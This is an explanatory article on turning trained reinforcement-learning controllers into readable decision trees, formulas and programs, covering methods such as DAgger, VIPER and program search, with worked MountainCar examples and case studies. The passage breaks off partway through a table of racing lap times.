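# Translating trained neural controllers into readable rules and code

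## What a readable form of a trained controller is

A controller is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. A simple example is a thermostat, which takes the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off. For harder tasks, such as controlling walking robots or the elevators of a busy building, engineers can train a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a long array of numbers that people cannot read. A readable form of such a controller is a decision tree, a list of rules, a formula, an automaton or a short program that a person can read and execute by hand. Researchers mostly use the word "policy" for what engineers call a "controller". The field that tries to make policies understandable is called explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers.

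### How a controller gets its weights

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A common test case is a small car in a valley, as described in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*. The state is two numbers, the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). Action 0 pushes left, 1 coasts and 2 pushes right. A run starts with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the bottom, and ends when the car reaches the flag at 0.5 on the right-hand hill or when 200 steps have passed. A push changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by as much as 0.0025, so the car can't drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough.

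After every action the environment returns a number, the reward. In MountainCar the reward is −1 per step. The return is the total reward of one run, so a run of 120 steps has a return of −120 and a run that never reaches the flag has −200. Training looks for a controller whose expected return is as high as possible. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step:

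Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the estimate for some state and action is −80, and the car then receives a reward of −1 and lands in a state whose best estimate is −75. Ignoring the discount, the new target is −1 − 75 = −76, so the update moves the estimate part of the way from −80 to −76. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates, and each correction shifts its weights a little. The finished controller picks the action with the highest estimate, and no term in the update measures whether a person could follow the result.

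A controller's actions also determine which states it encounters. A car that rocks efficiently keeps passing through some combinations of position and velocity and never reaches others. A controller's state distribution is how often each state occurs while the controller runs. Any claim that two controllers "mostly agree" depends on which state distribution is used to compare them.

### Why weights are hard to read

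In a simple feed-forward network, which consists of layers of units, each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Each step is simple arithmetic, but *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons why the whole network is hard to understand. First, it has hundreds or thousands of weights. Second, the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, and can even reverse, so a reader can't work out what that input does in isolation. Third, the units in the middle layers rarely represent anything with a name, because a meaningful feature is often a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

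One of the networks Craven studied directed an elevator car in a simulated ten-storey building. It had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units and 2 outputs, one for stopping and one for continuing. If every unit connects to the whole layer below, the network has 1,002 weights and biases. These describe completely and exactly when the elevator stops, and a reader could in principle use them to calculate each decision by hand, but they would not give anyone a general idea of when it stops.

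### The forms

A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests on the state, with an action at the end of each branch. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) gives one for CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Its content fits in a few lines:

```
pole velocity >= -0.286?
    no:  push left
    yes: pole angle >= -0.071?
             no:  push left
             yes: push right
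```

The lopsidedness is visible at once, since neither threshold is zero. The tree earned an estimated reward of 152.3, less than larger trees did.

A rule list presents the same kind of tests as a flat list, in which each rule pairs conditions with an action. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) extracts such rules for MountainCar, each covering a range of positions and velocities. One rule covers a car that is moving towards the left hill and has almost stopped. Pushing right has the best estimated return there, −29.4, which makes sense because the push adds to the car's momentum as it comes back down.

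In a formula, the action follows from arithmetic on the state. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, reduced a MountainCar controller to two conditions on the rescaled position x and velocity v:

```
A: |0.96 - 0.63/x^2 + 0.28/v - 0.22*x*v| <= 0.36
B: |1.39 - 0.28*x^2 - 0.30*v^2| <= 0.53
```

The car pushes left if A is false, coasts if A is true and B is false, and pushes right if both are true. This rule is short, but few people could picture it without drawing it.

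An automaton has a handful of internal states, each with an action, and conditions for moving between them. Which state it is in can record something about the past, so it suits networks that have memory; Saulières lists two works that convert such networks into automata. An invented one for MountainCar would be:

```
state L: push left;  when the car stops, go to R
state R: push right; when the car stops, go to L
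```

Programs are the most general of these forms. They can contain conditionals, loops and sequences of steps, and therefore any of the others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a MountainCar policy that is really three formulas and a comparison. Condensed, with p for position and v for velocity, it is:

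```
y0 =  0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575    (push left)
y1 = -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.63     (coast)
y2 = -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054    (push right)
take the action with the largest score
```

### Reading the MountainCar policy

Put the car at position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, and try two velocities.

| Velocity | y0 (left) | y1 (coast) | y2 (right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.52 | push right |
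| −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | push left |

The policy changes its action between these velocities. With p fixed at −0.5, the score for left is 0.0905 − 30.830v and the score for right is 0.4355 + 8.237v. They are equal at v ≈ −0.009. At this position, the policy pushes left when the car is moving left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, except above v ≈ 0.067, almost at the speed limit, where it coasts. Roughly, it pushes the way the car is already going, which builds up the car's swing, and pushes right when the car is almost still.

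The same algebra works at every position. Left and right tie when v = 0.0443p + 0.0133, and this equation reveals a fault in the policy. If the car starts at rest at −0.4, which the task allows, the policy pushes right. The engine and gravity cancel out at about −0.386, so the car creeps to about −0.37 and slides back, never going faster than about 0.001. The policy would push left on that stretch only if the car were moving left at 0.003 or more. The car never reaches that speed, so the policy keeps pushing right and the car stays on the slope until the 200 steps run out. From a start at −0.5, the first push carries the car to about −0.27, where the tie velocity is above zero, so the policy does reverse. Kohler and colleagues print the policy to illustrate a notation, so the fault doesn't weaken their argument. Finding it took only a few lines of algebra, which would not have been possible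 with a policy of a thousand weights.

### Three relations between a readable form and a network

What the fault shows about any neural network depends on how the code and the network are related. The three possible relationships are easy to confuse because the printed result can look identical in all of them.

The code may be a surrogate, which is a readable form fitted to the recorded decisions of a trained network, called the teacher. The linear policies of Kohler and colleagues are made this way. A surrogate supports the statistical conclusion that the teacher usually acts as the surrogate does on states like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the teacher shares a particular fault, and a network that taught the policy above might well climb out from −0.4. Nor does it show that the two choose their actions in the same way. The two MountainCar conditions of Dhebar and colleagues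 are a surrogate fitted to an opaque trained controller's decisions in successful runs. They differ from their teacher on about 8.1% of states and yet bring the car to the flag in 99.8% of runs. They work well as a controller, but they don't show what the teacher does on the states where the two differ.

An exact translation starts from the network's weights instead of recorded behaviour, and gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this for networks whose units output zero for a negative sum and pass a positive sum on unchanged. The method splits the domain wherever a unit could be on for some inputs and off for others, splits again wherever different outputs could be the largest, and forms a leaf once one action has the largest output throughout a region.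 Anything proved about the tree therefore holds for the network throughout the domain, and any mistake in the tree is also in the network, even in states that no test run visited. But exactness does not limit the tree's size, so the tree may have too many branches for anyone to read in practice.

The readable controller may instead replace the network. An engineer can use a surrogate for this or learn a readable controller directly from reward; Saulières counted 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that build surrogates. Conclusions drawn from the code then apply to the system in operation, so the fault at −0.4 has to be fixed. Agreement with the network matters only as a means to a good return. The readable controller may earn a lower return than the network, and the gap varies a lot with the task. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, compact policies almost always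 matched their teachers on simple control problems like MountainCar, but none could solve the Atari game Seaquest, where the state has 180 dimensions.

Fidelity is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the readable form and the teacher choose the same action. The surrogate of Dhebar and colleagues has a fidelity of about 92%. Faithfulness is broader and concerns whether the readable form matches the teacher's actions, rare failures and internal computation. A surrogate with 99% fidelity can still miss an important failure. An exact translation has perfect fidelity on every distribution within its domain.

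Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the controller's action from the readable form. Kohler and colleagues, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, divide it into the effort of computing one action and the effort of reading the whole form. These can differ, because a person follows only one branch of a tree to get an action but must read every branch to know the policy. A small neural network can take less effort to read in full than a very deep tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, similarly object that the trees researchers extract from trained networks are executable but often too large for people to understand reliably.

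### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Both surrogates and provable translations are older than the current wave of reinforcement learning. They grew out of research on rule extraction, which was under way by 1988 and at first dealt mainly with classification networks. (Some researchers did the reverse and wrote rules into a network's initial weights before training.) Many early methods searched through candidate if-then rules and tested each against the network, but the search grows rapidly, since n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible conditions. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun proved rules correct by passing ranges of values through the network's layers to show that no input satisfying a rule's conditions could produce a different answer. On a network that modelled a robot arm, one rule with limits on two joint angles certified 17.1%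 of all configurations as safe. About 11 rules covered half the space, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the rules became ever narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Thrun doubted that arbitrary networks could ever be turned accurately into compact rule sets. Craven's algorithm, Trepan, gives up exactness for brevity. It queries the network on as many inputs as it needs and grows a decision tree from the answers. For the elevator network it produced a tree of four tests, in which only one of the five branches ends in "stop". The tree agreed with the network on 89% to 92% of states, depending on the traffic in the building, and most of the disagreements fell where the network's own estimates for stopping and continuing were nearly equal.

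## Fitting a decision tree to the controller's decisions

Craven's Trepan works with any network that can answer queries, and the methods that engineers now use to fit trees to controllers need little more. Their main addition is a rule for choosing the queries, because a controller's own actions determine which states it meets. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the features, which are the quantities that the tree may test.
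2. Run the teacher on its task.
3. Record each state together with the teacher's action.
4. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the features.
5. Let the tree control the task, and record the states it reaches.
6. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states.
7. Add these pairs to the data, fit a new tree and go back to step 5.

The loop can run dozens of times. The engineer then keeps the tree that does best in fresh runs, which may not be the last one.

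The standard algorithm for step 4 is CART. Suppose that 100 recorded states of MountainCar contain 60 pushes to the right and 40 to the left. CART scores a group of states by its impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. The impurity here is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. CART tries every feature and threshold and keeps the test that lowers the average impurity most. If the test "velocity ≥ 0" produces one group with 55 rights and 5 lefts and another with 5 rights and 35 lefts, the average falls to about 0.18. CART then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of leaves. Counting mistakes instead of measuring impurity would work less well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that the count stays the same whenever both groups keep the majority action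 of the whole, so a useful test can appear to bring no improvement.

### Choosing the features

Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, so a short tree needs features that are meaningful on their own, which pixels are not. In the video game Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, and no single pixel gives the ball's height. A tree that used pixels would need separate branches for the different places the ball could be, and it could determine the ball's direction only by comparing images from different moments. An object list gives the ball's height and velocity as single numbers.

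*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) fitted a decision tree for Pong to an object list of this kind, although the teacher was a network that takes images as input. The tree and the teacher can use different inputs because the training data pair each action the teacher picks from an image with the object list for the same moment.

Even with an object list as input, some comparisons are hard to express in a decision tree. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on the heights of both, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the comparison with a staircase of thresholds. If the engineer adds the difference between the two heights as a feature, one test is enough. An oblique tree, whose tests use weighted sums of features, can also make the comparison directly, but such tests are harder to read.

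*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on games assumes a neural network that extracts the list of objects from the image. The readable tree then depends on an unreadable network. If the network misplaces the ball, the tree will apply its rules to the wrong position.

A tree's fidelity is limited if its features omit something the teacher uses. Suppose a teacher reacts to a warning light that the features omit, and that it pushes left in 70% of the states with one particular set of feature values and right in the other 30%. Any tree must give all these states the same action, so it can agree with the teacher on at most 70% of them, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. An engineer can check for this problem by growing a tree with no size limit. If the teacher always gives the same action for the same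 input and the tree still gets some of its own training states wrong, then states with identical feature values had different actions, and the features are missing something.

This check fails when the missing quantity moves together with a listed one. Bastani and colleagues' list for Pong includes the ball and the player's own paddle but omits the opponent's paddle. If the opponent's paddle usually follows the ball, a teacher that relied on that paddle could produce a tree that tests only the ball, and the tree and the teacher would agree as long as the paddle and ball moved together. The tree played perfectly, which shows that the list contains enough information to play Pong, but the teacher may have used something else.

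### Why copying recorded runs fails

An engineer could stop after step 4 and use the first tree. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that the tree learns only from states the teacher visits. One small mistake can take the system to a state the teacher never reaches. The tree has no relevant examples there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) saw this in two video games, with linear controllers as the students, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of Mario standing right up against one. The cloned controller often got stuck there. In a kart-racing game, the teacher was a person, and the cloned controller kept falling off the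 track. Recording more laps didn't improve it, because most laps were alike and showed no recoveries.

The damage grows faster than the length of the run. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task, due to Kääriäinen, in which each prediction takes the previous output as an input. A predictor that errs 1% of the time when the previous output is correct would average one mistake in 100 steps if its mistakes didn't affect later predictions. When it uses its own outputs as inputs, their formula gives about 9 expected mistakes in 50 steps and about 29 in 100.

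The general bound uses the cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher in a state drawn from the teacher's runs. Then

```
cost(student) <= cost(teacher) + T^2 * ε
```

A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it can spoil up to T remaining steps. For a run of 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 40 out of a possible 200. The extra cost is lower on many tasks, but the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T.

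### DAgger

Ross and colleagues address this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which adds steps 5 to 7. The data now include states the student reaches through its own mistakes, and the teacher supplies the right action for each. When the student gets stuck against an obstacle in the Mario game, DAgger adds examples of what to do there, so the next student can get away. The old data stay in the set, so each new student has to fit the teacher's normal runs as well as the recoveries.

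A neural teacher makes step 6 easy because it can return an action for any state, whereas a person would have to label thousands of odd situations. Step 5 is more of a problem because early students make bad decisions, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on real equipment. DAgger therefore lets the teacher take some of the actions during data collection. In the Mario game, halving the teacher's share after each round gave a slightly better controller than handing over completely after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, in stages about 4,250 long). When the share fell by only a tenth per round, the student improved much more slowly. In the kart game, DAgger's controller never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

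DAgger has a better bound:

```
cost(student) <= cost(teacher) + u * T * ε_N + a constant
```

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε_N is the lowest average disagreement that any student of the permitted kind could achieve over all the states from N rounds. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within about five steps, u is about 5, and with T = 200 and ε_N = 0.001 the extra cost is 1 plus the constant, which doesn't grow with the length of the run.

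This guarantee has three limits. First, some mistakes are irreversible, as when a pole falls over and the run is lost. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Second, the error ε_N may be much larger than ε, because the student now has to fit a wider variety of states, which a tree with few leaves may be unable to do. Third, the guarantee doesn't cover decision trees. The proof needs a fitting method whose average loss approaches that of the best possible student as the rounds go on, and Bastani and colleagues note that no such method exists for trees, so the evidence for using DAgger with them is experimental.

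### VIPER and the weighting of states

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although most of them hardly matter. A MountainCar controller that coasts for one step when it should push loses almost nothing. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, therefore gives each state a weight:

```
w(s) = V(s) - min Q(s, a)
```

V(s) is the return that the teacher can expect from state s, and the minimum runs over all actions. For a teacher that always takes the action with the highest value, V(s) is that value. If the two actions in a state have values of 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If they have values of 10 and 2, the weight is 8, so this state counts 80 times as much. Before each fit, VIPER draws a new sample from the collected data, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights, and then runs CART unchanged on that sample.

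The weight comes from an exact relation. The student's loss in a state is V(s) minus the value of the action it takes, and over a run these losses add up, on average, to the difference in return between teacher and student. Ordinary tree fitting can't penalize each wrong action differently, so VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst action. This is crude when there are more than two actions. With values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8 even if the only mistake the tree is likely to make would lose 0.1. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, changes the fitting algorithm so that each action has its own penalty.

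VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAgger's. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games and reached 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think that VIPER uses its branches for the critical states. On a much harder task, controlling a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees could still be smaller for the same performance.

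Some training methods produce a teacher that gives only a probability for each action, not a value. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the value. The resulting weights measure how much the teacher's probabilities differ between actions, which may have little to do with how much the choice of action affects the reward.

Finding a good controller can also conflict with describing the teacher accurately. Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why counting disagreements with the teacher is a bad way to find a good controller. The teacher walks left and, shortly before the end, turns off to collect a large reward. The right-hand end has a slightly smaller reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but gets no reward. One that always walks right gets nearly the full reward,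 even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. The second student is the better controller, but the first describes the teacher's behavior far more accurately.

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise VIPER because its objective measures similarity to the teacher only by whether the two actions match, and its weighting favours reward. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, they found that VIPER's tree could explain only about 40% of the agent's decisions. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the difference between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities, and they report better agreement and better play on three StarCraft tasks.

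Relabelling can also make the tree less like the teacher, because some of its branches deal with states that only a bad student reaches. Li and colleagues tested this on Pong with trees limited to a size of 80. VIPER scored 21.0 with relabelling and −7.6 without it, which is strong evidence that VIPER needs more than recorded runs. But even with relabelling, the distribution of states its tree visited was fairly far from the teacher's, at a distance of 0.3445, where 0 means identical. Dpic learned only from the teacher's own runs, played about as well as full VIPER and had a distance of 0.0871. So relabelling is not the only way to limit drift, at least in Pong. For a translation that should describe the teacher, estimating more accurately how much harm each mistake does may be the better way.

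A surrogate can also have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues fitted a 31-node tree to a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree, like the network, played perfectly in test games. An automatic proof tool then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball, a mistake the network did not make.

### How often small students keep up

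Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, fitting about 40,000 students to existing trained networks. About 35,000 were for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games with object lists as input. The students were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and very small neural networks, and the trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. They ran each student 100 times and rescaled its return to a scale with a random controller's return at one end and the teacher's at the other.

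DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on both the classic tasks and the robots. Students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the classic tasks, but on the robots and the Atari games even the best method produced students that fell short of their teachers on average. These averages combine all four kinds of student, so they do not mean that every tree failed. Trees tended to do best of the four on the Atari games, while small neural networks did best on the classic tasks. Some fairly readable students solved Pong, whose object list has 20 numbers, and half-cheetah, whose input has 17.

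The comparison provides less evidence about VIPER's weighting. VIPER was the best method on the Atari games, but Kohler and colleagues ran only five repetitions there and left out behaviour cloning. They couldn't test the weighting on the robots, because those teachers output continuous forces and the weighting needs discrete actions. They also left out teachers that supply only probabilities, for which Bastani and colleagues would have used the logarithms of those probabilities. Their trees failed to solve Seaquest, but each had at most 128 nodes, so this result applies only to small trees. VIPER's tree with a perfect score on Pong had 769 nodes, so a bigger tree might do better at Seaquest, though it would be harder to read.

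### Computer networks

In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019), Meng, Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to controllers that people might want to deploy. One of their teachers was Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality at which a video player downloads the next piece of a film. A bad choice can empty the player's buffer and freeze the picture. Meng and colleagues chose trees partly because the hand-written controllers for this job are already rules about the buffer and the expected download speed. Another reason is that a sensible controller does the same thing across large regions of its state space. Whenever the connection is slow and the buffer is low, it should pick a low quality, and a tree can cover all those cases with one branch.

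Their system, Metis, follows the teacher's runs. When the tree strays from them, Metis lets the teacher take over and records what it does. Metis then resamples the data with VIPER's weights. This helps the video player because downloading a huge piece with an almost empty buffer causes a long freeze, while downloading a slightly oversized piece with a half-full buffer does little harm. The resampling improved the viewer's experience on 73% of the recorded network connections. Finally, Metis prunes the tree to a size the network's operators can accept.

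The trees performed within 2% of the original networks, decided up to 27 times faster and used up to 156 times fewer resources. The savings matter on a phone, where loading the neural version added about ten seconds to page load time. The trees also helped find faults. Meng and colleagues improved Pensieve's quality score by up to 4% by working on the tree alone, and they used what they learned from it to redesign the network, which then scored 5.1% better on average. They used trees only for controllers that make decisions for a single device or switch. For systems that plan routes across a whole network, they used a different method because the inputs are graphs of varying shape.

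### A power grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a decision tree to a neural network that keeps a simulated power grid running. The grid has 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. An overloaded line may disconnect and push its load onto the others, which can end in a blackout. When a line is close to its limit, the controller can relieve it by changing how the equipment in a substation is connected, which sends the current along other paths. The controller has 219 such actions.

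Dmitruka and Freivalds ran the teacher and recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. The features were the teacher's own inputs, including the load on each line and the current connections in each substation. Because the teacher outputs probabilities, they drew three actions for each state, so the same state could appear in the data with different actions. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. They tested everything on 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks.

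| | No action | Teacher | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | – | – | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agrees with teacher's first choice | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Within teacher's top three | – | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean survival (steps) | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |
| Episodes lasting three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The tree matches the teacher's decisions more often than a forest almost a thousand times its size. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect this is because of the contradictory labels, which the forest may blend together while the small tree outputs the most common one.

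The tree's 78.3% agreement with the teacher is less impressive given that one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes the same action, a reconfiguration of substation 8. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, the other 99 leaves contribute at most 10.4 points of that agreement. The remaining 67.9 points must come from the large leaf, so always choosing its action would match the teacher at least 67.9% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds compare their students with a controller that does nothing, but not with one that always takes this action, so it is hard to say how much the tree learned about when to act. The tree and the forest also survived for almost the same number of steps, 472,802 and 472,804 in total, despite a 15-point gap in agreement. That would make sense if a few decisions that both get right determine the outcome of most episodes.

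Both students outlasted their teacher, which is surprising because they learned only from its recorded runs. The teacher was trained briefly and still chose its actions partly at random, so it sometimes took a poor one, whereas the tree always takes its first choice. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this as one explanation and the focus on stressed states as another. They report no run in which the teacher always took its first choice, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness. The tree was not safer in every respect, since it briefly drove a line to more than 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed.

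The tree and the teacher also depend on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse each controller's decisions became. The teacher depended mostly on line loads, above all the load on line 11. The tree depended mostly on how the substations were connected, and its first test checks the connection of a single element. The tree had access to all the teacher's inputs, yet it produced similar actions using different ones. Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, as they probably are in a power grid, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Dmitruka and Freivalds think that operators may find the tree easier to audit because they also reason about switching in terms of connections, but warn that the tree may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

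This matters to anyone who wants to use a branch of the tree to explain an action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a tree with DAgger, take the tests on the branch that leads to an action, and have a language model turn them into a sentence. In a simulated rescue mission, a branch that checks only for unexplored rooms suggests that the agent is exploring, while one that checks for rubble suggests that it is trying to clear a path to victims. For an agent that put exploration first, an expert judged that the explanations named the right long-term strategy in 90% of 20 cases, against 40% when the language model saw examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the branch. For an agent that put rescue first, the figures were 70% with the branch and 75% with the examples. People had written the strategies these agents followed,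 so there was a correct answer to compare with. There is no such answer for the grid network, and an explanation based on its tree would cite the connections in a substation for a decision that the network seems to have based mainly on line loads.

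## Searching for a formula or program that behaves like the controller

A decision tree gives one fixed action for each leaf. This suits a controller that only chooses between left and right, but not one that can turn a steering wheel by any amount. If a driving network turns the wheel left in proportion to the car's distance right of the centre line, a tree with eight leaves has only eight steering angles to imitate it with. The wheel jumps each time the car crosses a threshold, and a reader has to compare all eight leaves to notice that they approximate a straight line. A formula expresses the line with one multiplication. Formulas can also compare features directly, which ordinary trees can't, so "move to whichever neighbouring square has the most grass" is a single operation in a formula.

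The need for memory is a weaker reason to give up on trees. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, describe a controller that gets a car out of a tight parking space. The car goes forwards and to the left until it is close to the car in front, then backwards and to the right, and repeats this until it is clear. Halfway along the gap, the correct action depends on which way the car was going, so a tree that tests only position and angle can't represent this controller, but an automaton can, because its internal state records the direction. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a tree could also represent it if the last action were one of its features. The tree doesn't need a loop to repeat the manoeuvre, because the system runs the controller again at every step.

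Trees fail when the amount of information to store has no fixed limit. To find the shortest way through a large maze with few walls, a controller has to store a list of the squares it has visited, and this list gets longer as the maze gets larger. A program can store such a list and loop over it.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits data. Like tree fitting, it starts from recorded states and the teacher's actions. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula whose shape is known, but here the shape is unknown too, and there is no gradient for replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Many methods therefore evolve formulas by trial and error:

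1. Choose the features, the constants and a set of operators, such as +, ×, max and sin.
2. Generate a few hundred random formulas.
3. Score each one by adding its error on the recorded states to a penalty for its length.
4. Keep the formulas with the lowest scores.
5. Make new formulas from these by mutation, which changes, inserts or deletes a symbol, and by crossover, which swaps parts between two formulas.
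6. Go back to step 3 until the best score stops improving or time runs out.
7. Test the best formula on states that the search did not use.

In an invented example, p is a car's distance to the right of the centre line, v is the speed at which it is drifting further right, and the formula gives the angle by which to turn the wheel to the left. Two candidates remain:

| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score at 0.001 per symbol | Score at 0.002 per symbol |
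|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0.9*p + v` | 5 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| `0.9*p + v - 0.1*sin(p*v)*p` | 14 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.059 |

The nine extra symbols reduce the error by 0.009, or 0.001 each, so the two formulas tie at a penalty of 0.001 per symbol. At 0.002, the shorter one has the better score. A reader can see that the shorter formula steers the car back towards the centre, and more sharply if the car is drifting away. Few readers could picture the correction that the longer formula adds. That correction might be part of the teacher's real behaviour or an accident of the recorded states, and the only way to find out is to test the formula on fresh states. The engineer chooses the penalty, and a sensible value depends partly on the error's units. An engineer who doesn't want to fix the penalty in advance can print the best formula of each length and look for the point where extra symbols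 stop helping.

The set of operators matters as much as the penalty. Without a maximum operator, the search can only approximate a rule like "go where the most grass is", and the result will be long. But every added operator enlarges the search. With 20 possible symbols, there are 3.2 million sequences of five symbols, which a computer can list, but about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of 14, which is too many. Most of these sequences aren't valid formulas, but the number of valid ones grows similarly.

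DAgger's relabelling works for formulas as it does for trees, and the result is still a surrogate. By contrast, *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, by Dathathri, Gao and Murray, derives formulas from a network's weights. Each formula describes a set of inputs that provably contains, or lies within, the set that leads to a given action.

### Program search guided by a teacher

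Programs are harder to search for than formulas because they can also contain conditions and refer to earlier sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The programs were meant to imitate a neural network that received 29 sensor readings and set the steering and acceleration.

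They narrowed the search with a template, which they call a sketch. It allows a program to branch on conditions, and each branch ends in a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering. A PID controller adds three terms. The first is proportional to the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the second to the sum of recent gaps, and the third to the change since the previous reading. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and the numbers. It works as follows:

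1. Run the teacher for a lap and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List short programs that fit the template, tune their numbers to imitate the teacher, and start from the one that earns the most reward on the track.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and look up what the teacher would have done at each point.
4. List programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's on all the data so far.
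5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

This is a local search, since each round considers only programs similar to the current one. Step 3 is the relabelling from DAgger. The teacher is useful because the search can calculate how far a program's actions are from the teacher's at every recorded moment. The reward arrives only after a long drive, and a small change to the program can alter it erratically.

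One program that the search found for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. RPM is the engine speed, and TrackPos is the car's position relative to the middle of the track. Condensed, it is:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                          target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - RPM)
             + 0.01  * (sum of target - RPM over the last 5 readings)
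             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08 when the car is exactly on the centre line and −0.08 when it isn't, so the program allows a slightly higher engine speed there. The program mostly resists sudden changes in engine speed, because its third term is so strong. If the engine speed drops by 0.01 in one step, this term adds 0.49 to the output, as much as the first term would add if the speed were 0.12 below its target.

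Verma and colleagues ran the search on an easy track and a harder one called Aalborg, then repeated it with parts of the method removed. The table gives lap times in seconds. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race.

| | Easy track | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Program, full method | 61.6 | 158.9 |
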